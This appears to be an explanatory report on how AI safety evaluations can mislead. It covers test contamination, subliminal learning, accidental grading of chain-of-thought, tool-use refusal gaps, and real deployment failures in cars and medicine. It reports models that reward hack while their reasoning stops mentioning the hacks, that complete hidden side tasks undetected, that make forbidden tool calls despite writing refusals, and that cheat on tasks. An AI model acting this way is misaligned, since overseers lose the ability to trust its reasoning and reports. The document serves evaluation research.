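Marking the leaked questions wrong moves Baidu's ERNIE from first place to last. The word-for-word copies are strong evidence that the tests were in its training data, but the adjusted average probably understates its ability. On OpenBookQA, its score falls from 98.6 to 14.2. Only 14.6% of the questions were not leaked, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. The same calculation for GSM8K gives about 86% on the remaining questions, compared with 91% overall. Either ERNIE was also trained on many of the remaining questions, in a form that the strict matching missed, or it could have answered most of the leaked ones anyway.

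The matching seems to miss some leaked items. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems with more thorough tests, yet only 6.1% of its items counted as leaked for ERNIE, presumably because a match also required the separate reference solutions of HumanEval+.

Contamination can also occur when developers train a model to act as an agent. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Schaeffer and Räuker, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that were not in its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts at a set of computer tasks, while its predecessor never did. The model also kept following an old rule after the researchers changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess.

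When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test, an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In a separate check, researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonising a tune, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test used. This example is less convincing because music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice.

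Some developers document how they remove test questions. The team behind the K2-Horizon language models searched its training data for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in a benchmark, extended each match, and removed documents that overlapped too much. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so anyone who tests the model on one of the other 190 cannot assume that its questions were removed. The method also misses paraphrased or translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that after a developer has removed the exact questions, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data based on a test can point a model to the right answer.

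A safety test that has leaked into the training data can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking. If the test measures refusals, the leak can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts without learning to refuse similar ones.

*HARC* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist harmful requests, reports a check for overlap between training data and the prompts from four attack tests. None of the test prompts appeared in the main training data. The data for one comparison method shared topics with the tests but no exact prompts. This rules out memorised prompts, but the shared topics could still have helped the model trained on those data.

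Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it uses canary strings to exclude public alignment tests from training. These are unusual character strings that a test's creators put in its files so that developers can find and remove copies. The method works only if people keep the string when they copy the questions. Anthropic also says it built no close copies of its alignment tests for training, which outsiders would find hard to check from the model alone.

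### Data written by another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They may check this text for harmful content and assume that whatever passes is safe to use. Experiments on subliminal learning (Cloud et al., 2025) show that this assumption can be false. The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
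2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although its new training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way, and that code and written reasoning could also carry traits. They did not observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. A person checking the numbers could not tell whether they were safe to train on without knowing which model wrote them and which model would learn from them.

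Most of the signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token was under a prompt that gave the teacher a trait than under neutral prompts. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and about 71% for one prompted to give malicious responses.

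Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in more cases than earlier work had, but also found it fragile. LoRA is a cheap way to train an existing model further. The developer leaves each original table of parameters W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate values. The transfer disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

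How strongly the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment the trait was a liking for wolves, and the original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, the student mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers used the same system prompt in training and testing, but in only 12.9% when they tested that student without a system prompt.

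These results make subliminal learning less worrying for developers who train all of a model's parameters. For models trained with LoRA, however, an evaluation could miss most of an inherited trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

Models can also pick up habits by imitating the text they learn from. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest of these models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. Mythos Preview could have picked up the same habit even if its later training did nothing to encourage it.

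### What training rewards

Language models usually go through reinforcement learning after training on text. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a fixed program or another model. Developers assume that whatever earns a high score is what they wanted the model to learn.

It can be wrong to assume that a model that behaved well in training has learned the intended goal and will behave well elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example. A video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Its behaviour would look perfect in a test that kept the coin in the usual place.

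Language models can also learn to reward hack, that is, to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader. Anthropic checks its training tasks for such flaws in advance. These checks found many problems before Mythos Preview was trained, but missed some.

Developers can also weaken a safety test without training on any of its questions. If they repeatedly change the training until the test result improves, the model may do well on the test but no better elsewhere. Anthropic tries to prevent this by keeping some of its monitoring and audits out of the process. When one of these reveals a problem, the company builds a separate, simple test to use while working on a fix, and takes the training data for the fix from a source different from both. It considers the remaining risk low, but the audit results still influence training indirectly because the company acts on them.

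### When graders saw the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Evaluators read it for signs that a model means to do something harmful or suspects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone.

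A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence in a safety evaluation if training rewarded the model for making that reasoning look good. A grader that can read the reasoning may give a lower score when the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model could then learn to stop cheating, or just to stop writing about it. Developers therefore said they did not grade the reasoning, and people who relied on it as evidence assumed this was true.

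In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let graders see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved using graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason unseen or keep secrets.

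Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed to a smaller, separate error in Opus 4.6 and to the older Claude Opus 4. Graders had also been able to see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training pressure.

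OpenAI then reported that it had made the same kind of mistake, after it built a system to detect graded reasoning and ran it on past training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 8%, because it may cover only part of the training. Neither figure measures how much the reasoning changed the scores.

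The clearest evidence that such grading can do harm comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. In passages that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An evaluator who counted only the terms would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

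Mentions of hacking stayed about the same in a comparable run where graders could not see the reasoning, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline. That grading put direct pressure on the reasoning, so the size of the effect does not carry over to models whose graders saw the reasoning only occasionally or paid little attention to it.

### What the safety evidence lost

The damage depends on how much a safety argument relied on the reasoning. Any monitor that looks for stated bad intentions relies on it heavily, as does any evaluation that treats the absence of such statements as a good sign.

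Anthropic relied on it less. In its risk report, the company expressed little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It made the narrower argument that Mythos Preview would be worse at complicated tasks if it had to keep its reasoning about them out of the text. A separate test supports part of this argument. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, so the original wording probably held no hidden information that the model was using.

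But in one secret-keeping test, Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task undetected in about 3.8% of the runs with long reasoning, while earlier models did so in about 0%. Anthropic describes this as a modest but notable change in the model's control over what it writes. Mythos Preview was also generally more capable, so the result does not show that the grading error caused the change.

Redwood Research agrees that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning. It is more concerned that a company that cannot ensure its training follows the plan may also be wrong about other things its evaluations depend on. In another post, Redwood Research questions Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase its alignment risk. Such a conclusion requires both good test results and a developer who is right about what the model learned from.

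OpenAI looked for harm from its own error and found no substantial effect. Its main evidence was that letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores it gave, and that a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same result on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

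Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and reports that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error had caused its author. The evidence rules out a large effect but might miss a small one that matters. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, the penalty would apply to 1.5 attempts in every 100,000. That is too few to change the average score noticeably, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The review puts the chance that grading suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%.

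Whether so little pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI keeps confidential. The review's guess is ten trillion tokens in total. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them, and the reasoning changed its score in 1% of those cases, the model would have been trained under this pressure on about 1.5 billion tokens.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models. The experiments did not change the properties that OpenAI measured, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties. It is less sure about rare statements of harmful intent, which may respond to training at a different speed. It also notes that someone who did not trust OpenAI to report its evidence fairly would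 need to see more of it.

It seems unlikely that the accidental grading did much damage to the OpenAI models. This is less certain for Anthropic's models, because Anthropic reported that a larger share of training was affected and says it does not know the effect. Redwood Research also suspects that other parts of training do more to make reasoning uninformative, such as imitation of earlier models and pressure on final answers that carries over to the reasoning.

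Looking for the errors would have taken little effort. Redwood Research suggests inspecting what the grader received in 100 randomly chosen samples. If 8% of samples exposed the reasoning, the chance that this check would find none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the separate error in Opus 4.6, which involved fewer than 0.01% of the samples.

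## Assumptions about the inputs a system will receive

A developer can be right about everything in the training data and still be wrong about what inputs the system will receive in use. The safety arguments for the automatic brake and the chatbot both depended on those inputs resembling the test inputs. That resemblance involves four separate assumptions, and an evaluator needs different evidence to check each one.

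### Kinds, proportions, answers and preparation

Evaluators assume that their tests included every kind of input that will occur in use. If none of a person detector's 1,000 test images shows someone in a wheelchair, its test score will be the same whether it can detect 95% of wheelchair users or none of them. Chatbot tests may omit some of the ways people write prompts. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots did worse when volunteers wrote the prompts than in laboratory tests.

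The frequency assumption is that each kind of input will be about as common in use as in the tests. Suppose an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, flags 60% of patients who have it and 17% of those who do not. If 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alarm flags 24 of them and 163 others, so 13% of its alerts are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 have it, 7% of the same alarm's alerts are correct. An evaluator who knows the two rates can redo this calculation for any hospital where those rates still hold. The evaluator cannot do this for a gap in support, because nobody has a detection rate for wheelchair users to put into the calculation.

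Even if the inputs match perfectly, the correct answers may not. If X is the input and Y the correct answer, the stability assumption is that

P(Y | X) in use = P(Y | X) in the tests

The asthma patients in the pneumonia records broke this assumption, since sending them home would have changed their chance of survival. A change of definition can break it too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions of sepsis. One definition counted 5,832 cases and another 2,366. The same predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. AUC is the ranking measure used in the pneumonia study, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

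The processing assumption is that the software that prepares a system's inputs will turn the same facts into the same numbers after deployment as it did in the tests. An evaluator can check this without knowing any correct answers, but needs access to that software.

### Training-serving skew

Many developers use one program to prepare stored records for training and another to prepare live data for the running system. Training-serving skew occurs when the two programs compute the same input differently.

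Suppose a model uses a patient's average heart rate over the past six hours. A nurse measures 80, 90 and 130 beats per minute but enters the last reading an hour late. The training program reads the completed record and calculates an average of 100. The live program runs before the nurse enters the last reading, so it calculates 85. The model receives a reassuringly low average just as the patient is getting worse. A test on stored records would miss the problem because the training program calculated their averages after the late readings had been entered.

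Dutta and colleagues had to make several choices that could have caused skew. They matched each input the model's vendor specified to the nearest equivalent in their hospitals' records. Where the record did not include the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving, they entered "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. If the live program had left those fields empty, the model would have received a value that was not in its training data.

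Their test had a good chance of exposing such errors because it used live inputs as well as stored ones. For more than five months, the model scored every adult patient in real time every 15 minutes, and the hospitals hid the scores from clinicians. Engineers can also look for skew by saving the values that the live program computes, recomputing them later with the training program, and comparing the two.

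### Underspecification

A test can also fail to show how a model will behave in conditions the test did not include. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data (test data from the same source as the training data).

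Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the growth rate is 0.2 per day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. If a program fits β and D to early cases alone, its forecast depends on arbitrary choices such as the values it started from.

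Training leaves far more undecided in larger models. It usually begins from random numbers set by a "seed", and developers seldom have a reason to prefer one seed to another. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary of the research, describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the training process enforces. A developer may expect a detector to work with a new camera, but ordinary training and testing do nothing to ensure that it will if all the images came from old cameras.

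### Stress tests

A stress test checks a stated expectation about a model with inputs chosen for that purpose. D'Amour and colleagues use three types:

- A stratified test divides the test data into groups and compares the results, for example for children and adults.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

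To test image classifiers on inputs that differ from their training data, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data with different random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already learned from about 300 million images. They tested both on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted copies of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies of each model in brackets.

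| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in average accuracy shows that distorted images are hard for all the copies. The evidence of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, which for ResNet-50 was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the copies that performed best on distorted images, because scores on the two kinds of image had little or no correlation.

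The medical results matter more for safety, because a classifier that is right only about a fifth of the time is too inaccurate to rely on. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar-camera test had only 287 examples, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers found that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar types of camera but clearly differed in reliability for the unfamiliar one.

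Researchers found similar variation in language models using a contrastive test. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an older model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Each version compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and then with "a man is walking", and the researchers repeated this for other professions. The versions scored almost equally on the main task, but the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

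Underspecification is a different problem from the asthma rule, which made a model more accurate on the hospital's own test data. Here, a model without the fault may score the same as the others, but the ordinary test cannot identify it. A company that retrains a model with the same code and data should therefore repeat the stress tests, even if the main score has not changed. But those tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include.

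### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

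The software classified each object and then predicted its path, partly from a goal it assigned to that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Each time the classification changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions.

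| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
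| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car could not have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits, so the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

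The design wrongly assumed that the inputs it had to plan for did not include people crossing away from a crosswalk. The engineers who wrote the rules for assigning goals could have noticed this, and the behaviour was well enough known that Arizona had a law against it. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe by speed, type of road, weather and road surface, but none of those restrictions concerned what pedestrians might do.

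Road testing had not exposed the problem, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. This record was weak evidence of how the cars would handle pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, because it did not show how often the cars had encountered such pedestrians or whether a human operator had intervened.

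The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic brake during automated tests. In Volvo's simulations, that brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing such systems on public roads.

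### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening model looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject unclear images. In use, it rejected more than a fifth of the images it was given, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

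The developers had assumed that most photographs from clinics would be about as clear as those in the training data. This was mainly an assumption about frequency, since they had set a quality threshold and so expected some bad images. The threshold also served as a runtime input check and withheld doubtful results, as intended. But patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

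An accuracy test can easily miss this problem if it counts only the images that the model accepts. If a model accepts 790 of 1,000 images and is right about 95% of those, its measured accuracy is 95%, but only about 750 of the 1,000 images lead to a correct result. The nurses could have told Google about the lighting. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google learned of such problems by watching them work at 11 clinics.

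Google then changed the study's procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Google later wrote in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that training data should reflect image quality in real conditions, and that developers should monitor a system after launch.

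The model's accuracy on patients in Thailand was good. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its results found 84.8%. It referred 31.5% of patients, but the abstract combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unclear images, so it does not show how many patients still had to travel because of a bad photograph. The study ended in March 2020, before Google published its account of the clinics, so it is weak evidence about any later improvements.

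A more lenient threshold, though, can let a system give results for images that are too poor to assess. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a different system in India accepted 99.5% of eyes as clear enough to assess, while a specialist accepted about 93%. The system rejected only 8% of the images that the specialist considered unusable, so it gave results for most of the others without adequate evidence.

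### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert setting they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

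The difference came largely from what counted as a correct prediction. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing records to identify sepsis and treated the time a clinician intervened as its onset. This approach relied on the assumption that predicting the label would consistently amount to predicting the illness, but hospitals bill in different ways and clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

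Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, and researchers already knew that billing codes identify sepsis poorly. Epic's validation could not have revealed this problem if it used the same definition as the training data. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two teams disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis. A hospital that read only the AUC would have had no reason to suspect the disagreement.

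The model's performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside validations of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Adjusting only for how common sepsis is would therefore not be enough to predict how well the model works in a new hospital.

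In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84, so this is good evidence that the second version is better. Hospitals still cannot copy each other's alert thresholds, because to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37.

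The new results also depend on an assumption about which inputs are available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because these scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. As a result, the reported AUCs leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

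It is less clear how much the second version still depends on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues tested the same version in other hospitals. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison and found only a small drop. Both studies counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for infection, so neither can show how well the model finds patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

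According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the first.

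## Assumptions about the conditions of deployment and of the test environment

A safety result also depends on the conditions under which evaluators ran the system. For a language model, these conditions are largely software settings, and a developer or customer can change most of them in minutes without changing the product's name.

| Condition | Possible setting in a test | Possible setting in use |
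|---|---|---|
| Model version | The original model | A compressed or further trained copy |
| System prompt | The developer's standard instructions | A customer's own instructions |
| Tools and permissions | The model can only write text | It can send emails and delete files |
| Scaffold | The evaluator's software | A commercial product |
| Token budget (how much text the model may process per task) | Millions of tokens | A low limit that saves money |
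| Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Off | On |
| Length of run | Twenty steps | Thousands of steps over several days |
| Network access | None | The open internet |
| People who supervise the system or act on its outputs | A researcher who reads every transcript | A busy employee who approves most requests |

A mismatch between test and deployment conditions can bias a result in either direction. Tests without safeguards may make a product look more dangerous than it is, while tests in which a model can only write text may make it look safer. Conventional systems also depend on such conditions. Uber's road tests in Tempe, for example, relied on an operator to watch the road.

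### Compressed and retrained models

Companies often quantise a language model before deploying it, which means they store its parameters less precisely so that it can run on cheaper computers. A team may check that the quantised model still writes well and assume that it still refuses dangerous requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine of them, the quality score improved or fell by less than two points, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by more than eight. Compression is unlikely to have improved the model. The score measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text, so it may have risen for some other reason.

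The results depended heavily on the compression method. Seven of the nine cases came from the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store parameters in four bits. Refusal rates, as measured by a judge model, changed by less than three percentage points with the three mildest settings of a third format, GGUF. A second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on about 90% of them. The disagreements did not change the classification of any of the nine cases.

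The models had at most about seven billion parameters, and the tests used single English prompts, so these figures may not apply to large commercial models or to other languages. However, they show that a good quality score does not justify skipping the safety tests. A developer also cannot assume that compression always weakens refusals, since *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier research in which it sometimes strengthened them.

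Customers may also train a model further on their own examples. *Q-realign* (2026) reports more harmful answers after such fine-tuning, but its experiments varied the share of harmful examples in the training data, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning on a customer's ordinary data.

### From answering to acting

Many safety tests measure whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, but a company may then give the same model tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured how this affects refusals. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks paired with the software tools that would carry them out. They kept the wording of each request the same and changed the setting in steps. They first added a system prompt that encouraged tool use, then made the tools visible but told the model to answer in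 words, and finally told it to act.

The table shows how often four of the eight models refused.

| Model | Chat | With agent prompt | With tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

In chat, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B looked about equally safe. When told to act, Gemma still refused 78% of the requests, but Llama refused fewer than 10%. Across all eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from chat to action. The agent prompt alone made little difference.

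Part of the drop when the tools became visible could come from a change in scoring. A judge model scored the replies in the first two settings, while in the last two a program checked whether the tested model had called the harmful tools. The change in scoring cannot explain the further drop when the researchers told the models to act, because the last two settings were scored the same way.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but with tools present, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model refused it. All eight models have publicly available weights, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the drop in refusals may differ in commercial agents that reason before they act.

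*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and also found that refusals in chat were a poor guide to behaviour with tools. In the worst cases, a model's behaviour with tools did not match its chat refusals for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model can write a refusal and still make the forbidden tool call. An evaluator who reads only the text would count this as safe behavior. The paper distinguishes between unsafe advice, blocked attempts to act, and actions that take effect. Whether an attempt takes effect depends on permissions. If a test account cannot delete files, a model that tries to delete them does no damage in the test, but the same attempt could destroy a customer's records in deployment. Evaluators therefore need to count attempts as well as damage.

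### Scaffolds and token budgets

The scaffold can also change how much a model can do. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found an example in November 2025 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon automate AI research or keep themselves running without human help. METR treated failure at long tasks as evidence that they could not, so any setting that held the model back would have made it look safer than it was.

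METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR estimates how long people need for each of a set of software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. In METR's own scaffold, the estimated time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, it was under an hour.

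METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks and calls the comparison preliminary, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It suspects that Codex suits slightly different ways of working than METR's tasks require. The higher estimate is the relevant one for claims about the most the model could do, and METR accepts that another scaffold might raise it further. The lower estimate is probably more informative about what the model would achieve inside Codex.

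A tight token budget can also make a model look less capable than it is, because a run that stops early counts as a failure. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with this model. Performance improved only modestly beyond five million tokens, so the limit probably reduced the model's measured performance very little.

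Faults in the tests mattered about as much. METR identified seven problematic tasks. It says the broken tasks in its collection were ambiguous or assumed abilities that its agent lacked. Removing the seven raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. If it had counted those as successes and removed the seven tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes.

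None of this changed METR's conclusion that the risk was low. Most of its pessimistic projections for the next six months stayed below 20 hours, which it considered too short for the dangers it was studying. The same uncertainty would matter much more for a model close to that limit.

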